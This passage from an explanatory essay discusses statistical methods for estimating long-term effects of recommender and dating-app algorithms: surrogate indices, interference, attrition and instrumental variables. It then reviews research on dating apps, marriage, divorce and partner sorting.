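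μ(S, X) = average of Y among people in the observational sample with the same S and X

They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the groups. With random assignment,

estimated long-term effect = average μ in the treated group − average μ in the control group

Suppose a dating company wants to know whether a new ranking will lead to more marriages within five years. Its old records show that the chance of marrying in that time was 6 per cent plus 0.3 percentage points for each match in a user's first three months. In a three-month trial, users average 7 matches under the old ranking and 9 under the new one. The predicted marriage rates are therefore 8.1 and 8.7 per cent, an estimated effect of 0.6 percentage points. The company has this estimate nearly five years before it can compare it with actual marriages.

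Now suppose the new ranking produces extra matches by favouring people who reply quickly, many of whom want something casual. Among users with the same number of matches, those with the new ranking are 1 percentage point less likely to marry. The true effect is a fall of 0.4 percentage points (0.6 − 1.0), but the index still predicts a rise. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. This example violates the surrogacy assumption, which requires that, among people with the same surrogates and earlier characteristics, knowing who got the treatment would not improve the prediction of the outcome.

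The assumption can also fail even if the ranking affects marriage only through matches. People who are keen to marry may put more effort into the app and so get more matches. If an additional match raises anyone's chance of marrying by only 0.1 points, and keenness accounts for the rest of the 0.3, the two additional matches raise that chance by 0.2 points, not 0.6. The method also requires comparability, which means that people with the same surrogates and characteristics have the same average outcomes in both samples. Predictions based on records from 2018 could be wrong if people now use the app for different reasons. Finally, the method requires that nothing affect both who gets the treatment and how they fare, which random assignment ensures.

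More surrogates can help. The app could add the number of dates, the length of conversations and whether both people stopped using the app in the same week. It could also follow the trial's users for another year. If users with the new ranking are less likely to be living with a partner than other users with the same surrogate values, the index is missing something.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a training programme for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside, the programme raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set aside Riverside's later outcomes and used data from three other places to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare receipt predicted later work. An index based on the first 18 months gave an estimate of 6.1 points for the nine-year average. Assuming that the average effect over those 18 months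 would continue gave 11.7 points, and an index based on the first three months gave 1.1.

That result is impressive, but it depended on having the right surrogates. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same 18 months of data were compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports similar success in predicting 18-month revenue from subscribers. Neither test involved anything like choosing a spouse, where the important events are rare and happen mostly outside the app.

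A ranking algorithm also keeps running after the trial. The three-month index can predict the later effects of matches made in those three months, but it leaves out what another four years of the new ranking would add, which matters most if the effect accumulates. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) adapts the method to treatments that stay in place, but the adapted model still requires assumptions about the years nobody has observed.

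Many specialists at the workshop doubted that the assumptions hold on their platforms. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, predictions from non-experimental data sometimes had the wrong sign. One participant warned that teams may also start to target the surrogate itself. If users who return on the seventh day tend to stay for months, a team can raise the surrogate by sending everyone a notification that day, but returning then no longer predicts staying.

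The participants preferred to use past long experiments to learn which early effects predict later ones, though few companies have enough such experiments. If one group happens to contain more active people, it will score higher both early and late even if the treatment did nothing, which can make the early effect look more predictive than it is. Researchers can avoid this by randomly splitting the people in each experiment into two halves, then measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

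### When users compete for the same people

All these methods compare two groups of users, so interference between the groups can distort the results. Suppose Hanna and Eva both want to meet Tomas, who has time for one date. Under the old ranking, each has an even chance of meeting him. The app then gives the new ranking to Hanna alone, which puts her at the top of Tomas's list, and he picks her. The treated user gets one date and the untreated user gets none, an apparent effect of one date. If both women had the new ranking, Tomas would still go on one date, so launching it for everyone would have no effect on the number of dates.

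Job seekers can displace one another in the same way. On a feed, interference can make an effect look too small, because treated users may share posts with untreated friends, which makes the two groups more alike.

The best measurement of this bias comes from the accommodation site Airbnb, in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020). The researchers grouped listings that the same guests tended to look at into clusters, then tested a change in fees in two ways within one trial. In a random quarter of the clusters, they randomised each listing separately to a higher or lower fee. In the rest, they randomised whole clusters. Randomising individual listings made higher fees look more damaging, because guests could switch to a cheaper listing nearby. Holtz and colleagues estimate that interference accounted for 32.6 per cent of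 the apparent loss of bookings. This is a lower bound, because guests can also switch between clusters.

A dating app can go further and randomise whole towns, so that almost everyone who competes for the same partners has the same ranking. The cost is precision. People in one town resemble each other and share the same local events, so 1,000 users in a single town provide less information than 1,000 users scattered across the country. If N is the total number of users, m the number per town and ρ the share of the variation that lies between towns, the trial is about as precise as one that randomises this many individuals:

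effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 40 towns, 1,000 users in each and a within-town correlation (ρ) of only 0.01, the 40,000 users provide about as much information as 3,640 independent users. The smallest effect that the trial can reliably detect is therefore 0.093 SD, compared with 0.028 SD if all 40,000 were independent. Recruiting ten times as many users in the same towns raises the effective number only to about 3,960. The trial needs more towns, and a country has a limited number of them. The CoupLink trial compared one region of Japan with two others, so an event in one region, such as a rival's advertising campaign, could have been mistaken for an effect of the algorithm.

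Wang (2026) proves in *Experimental Design for Matching* that if one coin toss gives an entire market either the old or the new set of pairs, the uncertainty generally doesn't vanish however many people take part. Wang proposes randomising within smaller groups instead. Suppose Ann is with Carl and Beth with Dan under the old plan, and the two women swap partners under the new one. The swap affects nobody else, so the experimenter can toss a separate coin for each such group. This works if the organiser decides who is paired with whom, but a dating app can only suggest partners.

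Other designs use the two sides of the market. *Causal inference in two-sided randomization designs* (2026) analyses trials that randomise each side separately, so a pair may have two, one or no treated members. *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (2026) derives conditions under which randomising only the scarcer side removes the main part of the bias. On an app with three men for every woman, that would mean randomising only the women, who have less need to compete with one another.

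### People who leave and algorithms that change

The longer a trial runs, the more people drop out, which can create the appearance of an effect where there is none. Suppose half the users of a feed rate their lives at 4 out of 10 and half at 6, so the average is 5 and the SD is 1. A new ranking changes nobody's rating, but it annoys the less happy users, and a fifth of them leave. The average among those who remain is 5.11, so a survey on the platform would show an improvement of 0.11 SD, which is larger than the effects of Tinder's arrival on American students.

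The same problem could have hidden real harm from advertisements in the Facebook study if the users who most disliked them had left before the survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign of this. The median length of membership differed by only 11 days between the groups, and the average was slightly longer among users who saw advertisements. They also added imaginary long-standing members to the ad-free group until the medians were equal. The difference in valuations of Facebook between the groups remained insignificant, whether they gave these members the lowest or the highest valuations.

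Long-term effects are harder to measure on dating apps, because users who find a partner have good reason to leave. A study that follows only the remaining users would miss the outcome it most needs to measure. Researchers would have to collect contact details at the start and follow people through surveys or marriage records, whether or not they still had the app.

The algorithm may also change during the trial. A trial that spanned X's change of ranking weights in August 2026 would have averaged the effects of two different feeds. Recommenders also change without an engineer's decision, because they keep learning from new data. If the old and new versions learn from the same users' data, what treated users do can alter what the control group sees. Training each version only on data from its own users prevents this, but each version then learns from fewer people than it would after a full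 launch.

Sigerson and colleagues treat many long experiments as tests of a sequence of treatments. A five-year holdout can show the total effect of a company's changes over those five years, but not what five years of today's algorithm would do. To narrow the period, a company could start a new holdout every January and keep the earlier ones running. The difference between the groups that began in January 2025 and January 2026 would be the effect of the changes made during 2025.

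## Partner choice: what happened to marriage as dating apps spread

*What Happens When Dating Goes Online?* (Ershov, Fong and Yildirim, 2026) uses records from US states and finds that marriage and divorce rates generally fell in the median county over the two decades after 2002. National trends like these are weak evidence about the effect of dating apps, because wages, housing costs and religious belief were also changing, and any of them could have affected marriage. Nobody has randomly chosen which towns get the apps, so to isolate their effect, researchers compare people or places that the apps happened to reach to different degrees.

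### Comparing changes in two groups

The difference-in-differences method compares the change in a group that a new service reached with the change over the same period in a group it reached less. Suppose members of fraternities and sororities average 1.8 sexual partners a year before Tinder's launch and 2.2 afterwards, while other students average 1.4 before and 1.5 afterwards. The members' average rose by 0.4 and the other students' by 0.1, so the estimated effect is 0.3 more partners a year.

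Members had more partners to begin with, but that doesn't distort the estimate, because the method compares changes, not levels. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without Tinder both averages would have changed by the same amount. If growing fraternity parties would have added an extra 0.2 partners to the members' average anyway, the true effect is only 0.1. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without Tinder, but they can check whether the two averages changed by similar amounts in the years before it.

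A dispute over an American reality series illustrates how this assumption can fail. In 2009 MTV began broadcasting *16 and Pregnant*, which followed teenage mothers. The economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine (2015) compared areas where many people already watched MTV with areas where few did, and concluded that the series had reduced teenage births by 4.3 per cent. David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner re-examined the result in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions* (2020). The same method produced an "effect" in years long before the series began, and the original result disappeared once they allowed trends to differ with an area's ethnic composition or unemployment rate. Kearney and Levine defended their conclusion. Dating apps raise the same difficulty, because they too became available nationwide at about the same time, and the places that adopted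 them fastest may already have been changing in other ways.

The Tinder study is better protected against this problem than most, because any campus-wide change affected both members and other students. Büyükeren and colleagues use about 1.1 million survey responses from full-time undergraduates at some 500 colleges between 2008 and 2019. The gap in sexual activity between members and other students showed no trend before 2013. It widened after the summer of that year, by which time Tinder had introduced swiping and an Android version.

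The extra sexual partners did not lead to more couples living together. Relative to other students, the share of members living with a partner fell by an estimated 0.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way, against an average of 11 per cent. The share in any kind of relationship barely changed. This fits a theory in which easier search leads people to try more partners before they settle down. But the average student in the survey was 21, and each wave covered different students, so the results can't show whether members went on to marry later or less often than they would have without Tinder.

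Fraternity and sorority members also date non-members, so Tinder may have affected both groups. To test for this, Büyükeren and colleagues restricted the comparison group to non-members at colleges where only about 2 per cent of students were members, and the estimates hardly changed.

When they compared whole colleges instead, they got a different result for cohabitation, which rose more after the launch at colleges where more students belonged to these societies, including among students who did not belong. They roughly calculate that moving a college from the 25th percentile of Tinder use to the median raises the share of students living with a partner by 2.1 percentage points. That figure is credible only if colleges with many fraternities and colleges with few would otherwise have followed parallel trends, which is a bigger assumption than the one about students on the same campus.

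Most people who marry are no longer students. *The Rise of Online Dating and Heterogamous Marriages* (Hwang, de Paula and Yang, 2026) covers the whole country from 2008 to 2018. It uses Google searches for the names of eleven dating platforms to measure each one's popularity by state and year, then compares states where a platform's popularity rose by different amounts. It finds little or no change in marriage and divorce rates. Estimates that were significant at the 10 per cent level or better were no larger than 0.1 percentage points for a rise of one standard deviation in popularity.

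Hwang and colleagues describe two other studies of marriage rates. Jung and Lusher (2026) used a similar search-based measure of Tinder's popularity and found no effect on marriage but an increase in divorce and separation. Bellou (2015) found that the spread of broadband between 2000 and 2005 raised marriage rates among young American adults.

### Using app use in neighbouring counties

A county's marriage market partly determines its app use. Where there are many single people, more people will use dating apps, and the marriage rate would differ from other places even without the apps. Economists try to separate the apps' effect from these existing differences with an instrumental variable, something that changes app use and affects marriages only through that change.

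Suppose app use rises in the counties surrounding yours. Local users now have more profiles to look at, so app use in your county rises by 10 per cent, and a year later the county has 2 per cent fewer marriages. If the neighbours' app use affects your county's marriages only through your county's app use, each 1 per cent of extra use reduces marriages by 0.2 per cent (2 ÷ 10). The random invitation to try a new ranking, in the first section's example, was the same kind of instrument, and its effect on dates was likewise divided by its effect on use.

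Suppose a large employer in the region had closed, which gave people more time for apps and less money for weddings. If the closure alone reduced marriages by 1 per cent, the true effect of the apps is half the estimate. The error is larger when the instrument is weak, meaning that it hardly changes app use. If the neighbours had raised your county's app use by 1 per cent instead of 10, the closure alone would look like a 1 per cent fall in marriages for every 1 per cent of extra app use.

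Ershov and colleagues used this method on about 2,000 US counties. Their instruments were dating-site or app use in counties 20 to 100 km away and those counties' incomes, populations and other characteristics. They argue that people at that distance see one another's profiles, while local shocks rarely spread that far so quickly. They measured the use of dating websites on computers with a panel of households from 2002 to 2013, and the use of phone apps with two panels of phone owners between 2017 and 2023. They paired each year's use with the next year's marriages and divorces.

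In the desktop period, a 1 per cent rise in use increased divorces by 0.50 per cent and had no detectable effect on marriages. In the phone period, a 1 per cent rise reduced marriages by 0.40 per cent and divorces by 0.33 per cent. If the estimate for marriage held for bigger changes, doubling app use in a county would reduce marriages there by about 24 per cent.

Without the instruments, the same data show almost no relationship between phone apps and marriage. The coefficient, on the scale that Ershov and colleagues use, is −0.014 without them and −0.636 with them. They suggest that the estimate without instruments is too close to zero partly because the panels measure app use badly. In the desktop data, a county needs only two households to be included. They could be right, but measurement error alone would explain the 45-fold difference only if about 98 per cent of the variation in recorded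 app use were noise.

The instruments are also weak. Researchers judge an instrument's strength with an F-statistic, which by a common rule of thumb should be at least 10. By the stricter measure Ershov and colleagues report, the F-statistics for marriage and divorce are between 2.2 and 3.1. They warn readers about this and report two somewhat reassuring checks. Instruments based on more distant neighbours were stronger and gave estimates in the same direction, while randomly chosen counties showed no effect. The check with random counties helps to rule out a coincidence of national trends, but it can't rule out a regional shock, because counties scattered across the country don't share one.

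In the desktop results, the instruments together predict a county's marriages better than chance (p = 0.003), yet the estimated effect of dating sites on marriages is almost exactly zero. Either the instruments are too weak to detect a real effect, or the neighbours' characteristics affect marriages in some other way, which would violate the assumption the method depends on.

### Who marries whom

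Even if apps leave the number of marriages unchanged, they could change who marries whom. People tend to pair with others of similar education, race, age or income, a pattern called assortative matching. They do this partly by preference and partly because they meet in schools, workplaces and neighbourhoods that are already sorted. Apps introduce strangers from outside those circles, which should produce more mixed couples. But many apps let users filter by race or education, so people who want a similar partner can find one faster.

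Hwang and colleagues studied 766,074 people who married between 2008 and 2018, of whom 87.7 per cent had a spouse of the same race. When Tinder's popularity in a state rose by one standard deviation, the share of same-race marriages fell by 0.9 percentage points, nearly a third of the national decline over the decade. An equal rise in eHarmony's popularity reduced the share by 0.4 points, while equal rises for Match.com and Zoosk increased it by 0.5 points each. Platforms made little difference to whether spouses had the same level of education, except for Coffee Meets Bagel, whose growth reduced the share of same-education marriages by 0.4 points.

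The Tinder estimate is less secure than its size suggests. It is significant at the 5 per cent level when Tinder is considered alone, but only at the 10 per cent level when all eleven platforms are included. Five of the 22 estimates (eleven platforms, two outcomes each) reached the 10 per cent level, compared with about two expected by chance if no platform had any effect. States where Tinder became most popular had followed the same trend as other states before 2013, which supports the parallel-trends assumption, but a clear drop in same-race marriages appeared only in the year after the launch.

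The method also assumes that a given rise in popularity would have had the same effect in any state. The assumption could fail if people in Massachusetts, where Tinder was most popular, were also more willing than people elsewhere to marry across racial lines once they had the chance. Hwang and colleagues adjust for racial attitudes in each state, as measured by surveys, which makes the assumption more plausible but can't prove it.

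Filters may explain part of the difference between platforms. Tinder had no race filter, while Match.com and Zoosk did. But eHarmony also offered one to paying users, and its growth was still associated with fewer same-race marriages. Hwang and colleagues surveyed 1,986 Black and White Americans aged roughly 31 to 51 about their serious relationships. Their main analysis used 402 respondents who had had at least two such relationships, and compared partners met online with partners the same person had met elsewhere. This controls for anything constant about the person, such as an upbringing in a mixed neighbourhood.

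Overall, meeting online made no clear difference to whether partners were of the same race. In densely populated states it lowered the chance by about 9 percentage points, though not among people with a strong preference for their own race. In sparsely populated states, online partners were more often of the same race if the person used race filters. This result came from filter users who also had a strong same-race preference. The analysis of these states included only 195 people, and the survey didn't ask whether they had used the filter to find that particular partner.

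Ershov and colleagues found almost the opposite for race. In the phone period, a 1 per cent rise in app use increased the share of same-race couples by 0.064 per cent. In the desktop period they found no effect on this share, but higher use reduced the share of couples with the same education, mainly because more wives had more schooling than their husbands. In South Korea, by contrast, Lee (2016) found that a dating platform increased sorting by education while reducing sorting by occupation and by where people lived, according to Hwang and colleagues.

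### Why the results disagree

The American studies of marriage, divorce and race compare as follows:

| Study | Services | Marriages | Divorces | Same-race couples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ershov and colleagues, desktop | Dating sites, 2002–2013 | No clear change | Up | No clear change |
| Ershov and colleagues, phone | Apps, 2017–2023 | Down | Down | Up |
| Hwang and colleagues | Eleven platforms, 2008–2018 | Little or no change | Little or no change | Down with Tinder and eHarmony, up with Match.com and Zoosk |
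| Jung and Lusher | Tinder | No change | Up | Not studied |

Some of these differences could be real changes over time. People aged 45 or over made up more than half of dating-site users in the desktop panel but less than a fifth of app users in the phone panels. Older users are more likely to be married, and a dating site gives them a way to look for someone else. Ershov and colleagues found that use by people over 35 accounted for the rise in divorces in the desktop period, whereas use by younger people increased marriages. Users' ages could therefore explain why divorce rose with websites and not with phone apps. They don't explain why Jung and Lusher found more divorce with Tinder, whose users are mostly young.

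The stage of an app's spread may matter too. Hwang and colleagues got the same estimate for Tinder when they kept only the years around its launch, when many people were using a dating app for the first time. In Ershov and colleagues' phone data, which begin in 2017, app use peaked in 2019. Extra use in that period may often have meant more swiping by existing users, which might not have the same effect as the arrival of a new way to meet people.

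Another possible explanation is the mix of platforms. Ershov and colleagues combine all dating services. If the popularity of Tinder, eHarmony, Match.com and Zoosk each rose by one SD, the estimates of Hwang and colleagues imply that same-race marriages would fall by only 0.3 percentage points overall, because the effects mostly cancel. If Match.com grew more and Tinder less, the estimates would imply a rise. Both teams could then be right about race. Estimating each app's effect separately in the phone data would test this.

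Search volumes and app sessions also measure different things. People may search for "Tinder" because they have read about it in the news, and regular users open the app without searching. Hwang and colleagues therefore describe their measure as the attention a platform attracts in a state, not as its use. App sessions measure use more directly, but a small local panel measures them with a lot of error. Such error usually hides effects, so it could explain why one study finds an effect and another doesn't, but it is unlikely to explain two clear effects in opposite directions.

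The studies also count different couples. Hwang and colleagues look at people who married during the study period, while Ershov and colleagues look at all married couples in a county, most of whom married years earlier. That makes the size of the Ershov estimate hard to believe. In a county with 20,000 married couples and 800 weddings a year, it implies that a 10 per cent rise in app use would add about 0.57 percentage points to the same-race share, or 114 couples. Only about 100 of the 800 weddings would normally be between people of different races, so even if all of those had been same-race weddings instead, the increase would be smaller than 114. Unless higher app use had lasted for years, much of the change must have come from divorces, from people moving in and out of the county, or from a flaw in the method.

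A similar calculation casts doubt on the fall in divorces in the phone period. Ershov and colleagues suggest that divorces fell partly because fewer people were marrying. In the same imaginary county, a 1 per cent rise in app use would prevent about 3 of the 800 weddings and, if the county has 400 divorces a year, 1.3 divorces. The prevented weddings could account for all 1.3 divorces only if about 40 per cent of those couples would have divorced almost at once.

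The pandemic might also explain the falls in marriage and divorce. Ershov and colleagues left out app use in 2020 and 2021, but they pair each year's use with the next year's outcomes, so their analysis still appears to include the marriages and divorces of 2020. Lockdowns closed wedding venues and courts that year, and the rules were stricter in some regions than in others. If app use in 2019 happened to be higher in the regions with stricter rules, the apps would seem to have reduced both marriages and divorces. Adjusting for national trends would not remove this regional difference, and neighbouring counties would share it.

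The studies cover different periods, platforms and users, which could explain some of the differences in their findings, but the largest disagreement most likely comes from the instruments. Without the instruments, the county data show no clear effect on marriage or divorce, much like the state data. I therefore put little weight on the estimate that phone apps substantially reduced marriage.

The American evidence suggests that dating services have had little effect on the number of marriages, but their effect on divorce is still unclear.

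### Whether couples who met online are happier

Surveys that compare couples who met online with couples who met elsewhere give mixed answers about relationship quality. *The demography of swiping right* (Potarca, 2020) studied 3,245 people from a 2018 Swiss survey who had met their partner in the previous ten years. In general, those who had met through a dating app were as satisfied with their relationships and lives as those who had met in other ways. They also intended more strongly to move in together than couples who had met offline, which doesn't fit the idea that apps produce only casual relationships. App couples more often differed in education and lived further apart.

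A larger international survey, *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love* (Kowal and colleagues, 2025), covered 6,646 partnered people in 50 countries. Those who had met their partner online reported somewhat lower satisfaction and less intense love. Ershov and colleagues cite American research with conflicting results, including a 2013 study in which marriages that began online were less likely to break up.

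Such surveys can't show how meeting online affects a relationship, because people who meet online differ from those who don't. Potarca points out that app users may have less traditional views of family life, may be more outgoing, or may have turned to an app because they had little time or few single people nearby. Any of these differences could affect a relationship, however it began. Potarca adjusts for age, previous marriages, time pressure and the type of area where people live, but can't adjust for differences the survey didn't record.

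Surveys of existing couples also leave out those who have separated, which can make the group with more separations look happier. Suppose 100 couples meet online and 100 offline, and 30 in each group are unhappy. By the time of the survey, 20 of the unhappy online couples have separated, perhaps because they know how easily they can find someone else, but only 5 of the unhappy offline couples have. Among the couples still together, 10 of the 80 who met online are unhappy (12.5 per cent), compared with 25 of the 95 who met offline (26 per cent).

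The relationship histories that Hwang and colleagues collected avoid part of this problem, because they include relationships that have ended and allow comparisons between one person's relationships. Meeting online made no significant difference to how long a relationship lasted, but the estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with a risk of breaking up from about 30 per cent lower to about 30 per cent higher. People also change between relationships. Someone who met a first partner at university and a second on an app after a divorce may be looking for something different the second time, and comparing the two relationships cannot fully separate that change from the effect of the app.

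## Partner choice: what the matching algorithm itself changes

Studies of marriage and divorce rates measure the effect of dating services as a whole. Several companies have changed only how their service chooses profiles, or what it tells users about those profiles, and let academics publish the results. This evidence is stronger than the county data, but it covers outcomes that come long before marriage.

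### How a platform turns predictions into a list

Users' own filters narrow the pool of partners before the matching algorithm does. *Happy Birthday?* (Otani, 2026) studied IBJ, a Japanese marriage platform whose members pay substantial fees and work with a consultant. About 99 per cent of members' saved searches set an age range. An income range was also set in 77 per cent of women's searches and 10 per cent of men's. Members' stated age limits alone leave the average person with about a quarter fewer potential partners than there are active members.

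The platform then ranks the people who remain, and the results depend heavily on what it tries to maximise. Sekiya and colleagues simulated this with data on about 8,000 men and 5,000 women from CoupLink. Showing each man the women he was most likely to like produced an average of 5.4 likes per woman and 0.04 matches per man a day. Showing him the women he was most likely to match with, roughly as CoupLink already does, produced 3.7 likes per woman and 0.12 matches per man. A company that judged the two rankings by likes would therefore choose the one that produced a third as many matches.

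Counting matches has a flaw too, because a woman who matches with ten men in a day can't get to know them all. Sekiya and colleagues allow for this by assuming that she pursues one of that day's matches, chosen at random. If she can expect μ matches that day, each man's chance of matching with her is multiplied by

(1 − e^(−μ)) / μ

The factor that multiplies the chance of a match is 0.95 for a woman who expects 0.1 matches and 0.32 for a woman who expects three. A 2 per cent chance of matching with the woman who expects three is therefore worth about 0.6 per cent, less than the 0.95 per cent that a 1 per cent chance with the other woman is worth.

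The company decides which of these measures to prioritize. CoupLink pays particular attention to the share of users who get at least one match, because it affects whether they stay. Neither this target nor the total number of matches includes marriages. A dating app would rarely observe these, and it usually loses both customers when they marry.

### A ranking that produced more matches

Rios, Saban and Zheng (2022) worked with an American dating app that had about 800,000 active users and showed most of them three profiles a day. *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization* describes their algorithm, which gives more weight than the company's own to how likely the other person is to return a like. It also accounts for how many matches a user has had recently. The researchers had used an earlier change in the app to estimate that each additional recent match made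 a user at least 3 per cent less likely to like the next profile.

The researchers chose Houston at random from the three largest markets in Texas and ran the new algorithm there for a week in August 2020, while Austin and Dallas–Fort Worth kept the old one. Matches in Houston rose from 704 in the previous week to 890, while matches in the other two markets combined went from 2,014 to 2,004. The new algorithm increased matches by an estimated 27 per cent, although users in Houston sent 9 per cent fewer likes. A second trial, in Austin, also found an increase of at least 27 per cent.

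The trial treated only one city, so a local event could have caused the rise. Two results make that less likely. Houston's improvement was more than twice the next largest among all the company's markets with at least 400 matches a week, and the Austin result also points away from coincidence. The trial may understate the algorithm's potential effect, because the company's business rules let the algorithm choose only 38 per cent of the profiles shown.

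It is less clear how long the gain would last. The new algorithm was quicker to show users the people who had already liked them, but the published counts suggest that the gain didn't come from using up a stock of unanswered likes. Likes from before the trial week led to 403 matches, compared with 415 from the equivalent older likes in the week before, so the whole increase came from likes that users sent during the trial. Some of those likes might still have become matches a week or two later under the old algorithm, and a one-week trial can't show how many.

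### Limiting the exposure of popular users

Recommenders often give already popular people even more exposure, a tendency known as popularity bias. In the region around Tokyo, the top 0.1 per cent of women on CoupLink received 4.6 per cent of all recommendations. These women returned likes unusually often, which raised their ranking, but their matches were only about a third as likely as other women's to lead to an exchange of messages.

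Sekiya and colleagues' alternative goes through all possible pairs, starting with the most likely match. For each pair, it recommends the woman to the man unless his list is full or her expected number of matches that day has reached 1.5. Few women reach that limit. In the simulation, the alternative produced 21 per cent fewer matches in total than CoupLink's existing method, but it raised the share of women with at least one match on a given day from 8.6 to 9.3 per cent.

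In the real trial, which ran for two weeks in January 2026, the additional likes did not clearly change women's chance of a match, and messaging fell slightly. When the researchers left out the top 0.1 per cent of observations (each observation is one woman on one day), the chance of a match rose by about 0.5 percentage points for the rest, but messaging still did not increase.

Sekiya and colleagues conclude that the limit helps almost everyone. They may be right, but they left out the most popular women to explain a disappointing overall result. They also describe their significance tests as suggestive, because the trial had only one treated area and one comparison area. The trial is stronger evidence that an algorithm can redistribute attention than that it can start more conversations.

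### Telling users who already likes them

A platform can also keep its ranking and change what users know about each other. Many apps charge users to see who has liked them. In 2016, one platform gave this feature free for a month to 50,000 randomly chosen new users, while another 50,000 went without it. In *Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets*, Yoo, Yao and colleagues (2025) analysed the 15,805 heterosexual users in the trial who viewed profiles one at a time on the mobile app. They counted a match when a conversation the user started reached four messages, two from each side.

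Men with the free feature averaged 0.28 matches with people who had already liked them, compared with 0.25 for other men. For women, the averages were 0.41 and 0.32. The people in these matches also differed more in age, race, education and body type, but less in popularity. Their average age gap was 4.5 years, compared with 4.1, and 61 per cent of the pairs were of different races, compared with 57 per cent. Yoo and colleagues think people hesitate to approach someone who seems out of reach, and that a visible like removes the doubt. Consistent with this, the feature had its largest effect on messages to people who had seemed unlikely matches.

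However, only about a third of the matches were with people who had already liked the user. Across all matches in the trial, the feature hardly changed how often users matched with someone of a different race. Such pairs made up 58.1 per cent of matches in the treated group and 57.5 per cent in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. The feature did slightly widen the age gap between matched users, which was 4.9 years in the treated group and 4.7 in the control group.

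Yoo and colleagues also built a model of users' preferences and simulated which couples would form if searching and making contact took no effort. In one version, the obstacles to searching explained about 14 per cent of men's sorting by age and 26 per cent of their sorting by race. On those estimates, most of the sorting comes from users' preferences and would remain even if their search were better informed. These percentages are less secure than the trial's direct comparisons because the model depends on an assumption about how people weigh the risk of rejection.

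### Whether anyone can predict compatibility

Given one profile that a man liked and another that a man skipped, CoupLink's model assigns the higher probability of a like to the liked one about 91 per cent of the time. But a model could score well by identifying the men who like almost everybody and the women who appeal to almost every man, without predicting which two people suit each other.

Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017) separated these possibilities in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* Single people completed more than 100 measures of their traits and preferences, then met on four-minute speed dates and rated their interest in each other. Each rating has three parts: how interested the rater usually is in people, how much interest the other person usually receives, and what is particular to the pair. Suppose the average rating at an event is 4, Hanna usually gives ratings 1 point above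 average, and Tomas usually receives ratings 2 points above average. We would expect Hanna to give Tomas a 7. If she gives him an 8, the extra point is particular to the two of them.

Machine-learning models predicted 4 to 18 per cent of the variation in how much people desired others in general, and 7 to 27 per cent of the variation in how much others desired them. They could not predict the desire specific to a particular pair, which a service that promises compatibility has to do. The participants met for only four minutes, and richer data might improve the predictions, but the result is a good reason to doubt that questionnaires can identify a suitable partner in advance.

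The dating site OkCupid tested its compatibility scores by showing some pairs false ones. *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, by the site's co-founder (Rudder, 2014), reports that some pairs with a true score of 30 per cent were told they were a 90 per cent match, and some good matches were told they were bad ones. The site revealed the correct scores afterwards. According to Refinery29 (2014), a first message led to a conversation of at least four messages 17 per cent of the time for bad matches who were told they were good, and 16 per cent of the time for good matches who were told they were bad. Pairs did best when the score was both high and true, so the algorithm had some predictive value, but being told they were a good match helped pairs about as much as being one.

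People may keep writing because they trust the match score, so an exchange of four messages is weak evidence of attraction. One user commented under Rudder's post that she had talked for two hours with dates who bored her, hoping things would improve because the site had rated them above 90 per cent.

Behaviour on a screen may also be a poor guide to what happens in person. Rudder found that people who had used OkCupid's short-lived blind-date app enjoyed their dates more or less regardless of the other person's looks. Online, the women who had used the app judged men by their looks as much as everyone else did. A ranking trained on likes will learn the preferences people show when they look at photographs.

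### From a first approach to an engagement

These studies stop at different points between seeing a profile and marrying:

| Study | What changed | Last outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| Rios and colleagues | Ranking | Match |
| Sekiya and colleagues | Limit on popular users' exposure | Messages |
| Yoo and colleagues | Free information on who liked the user | Conversation of four messages |
| Rudder | Displayed compatibility score | Exchange of contact details |
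| Otani | Displayed age | Accepted marriage proposal |

None of the four company experiments followed users into a relationship or marriage. Otani explains that marriage registers do not record how couples searched for a partner, while most platforms' data end around first contact. He describes Lee's study of a South Korean platform as a rare exception because it linked behaviour on the platform to eventual marriages.

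IBJ's records follow members further towards marriage than most do, because members must report an engagement when they leave and the contract penalises those who hide one. Men who approached women on the platform sent an average of 170 applications for a first meeting. These led to an average of 2.7 periods of early dating, 0.23 exclusive relationships and 0.15 accepted proposals, or roughly one accepted proposal for every 1,100 applications. Because there are so many steps between an application and a marriage, a change that increases applications need not increase marriages.

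In Otani's natural experiment, applications and accepted proposals moved in opposite directions. On a member's birthday, the age on the profile rises by one year while the rest stays the same. In roughly the three months after their birthdays, women aged 25 to 45 received an estimated 8 per cent more applications than they would have without the change, but those applications led to about 8 per cent fewer accepted proposals. More of the applications came from older men, whose applications led to dating less often. A platform that used applications as a surrogate for marriages would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

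The fall in proposals is less certain than the rise in applications, because members become less active the longer they stay and Otani adjusts only the estimate for applications for this. However, men's proposals rose by about 5 per cent after their birthdays, so declining activity is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

### What a trial that reached marriage would need

Such a trial would need very many users. Suppose 3 per cent of an app's users marry each year, a third of them to someone they met on it. A ranking that produced 10 per cent more of these marriages, without affecting any others, would raise the overall rate only from 3 to 3.1 per cent. To detect that, a one-year trial would need about 457,000 people in each group, more than the app in the Texas trials could supply. If the difference continued for five years, nearly 100,000 per group would be enough. Randomising whole towns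 to prevent interference would raise both numbers.

Researchers would also need each person's full legal name, date of birth and permission to look up marriage records years later, even if the person had deleted the app. A statistical office could link the records and return only totals for each group, so that neither the company nor the researchers learned who had married. This would be easiest in countries such as Denmark and Sweden, where a central population register gives everyone a personal number, and harder in the United States, where states and counties keep the records. If the linking missed a fifth of marriages in both groups, the trial would need about a quarter more people.

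Marriage records leave out unmarried couples who live together, so the researchers would also need a survey. They would have to check which spouses had met through the app to tell whether a ranking had led to more marriages or only to different ones.

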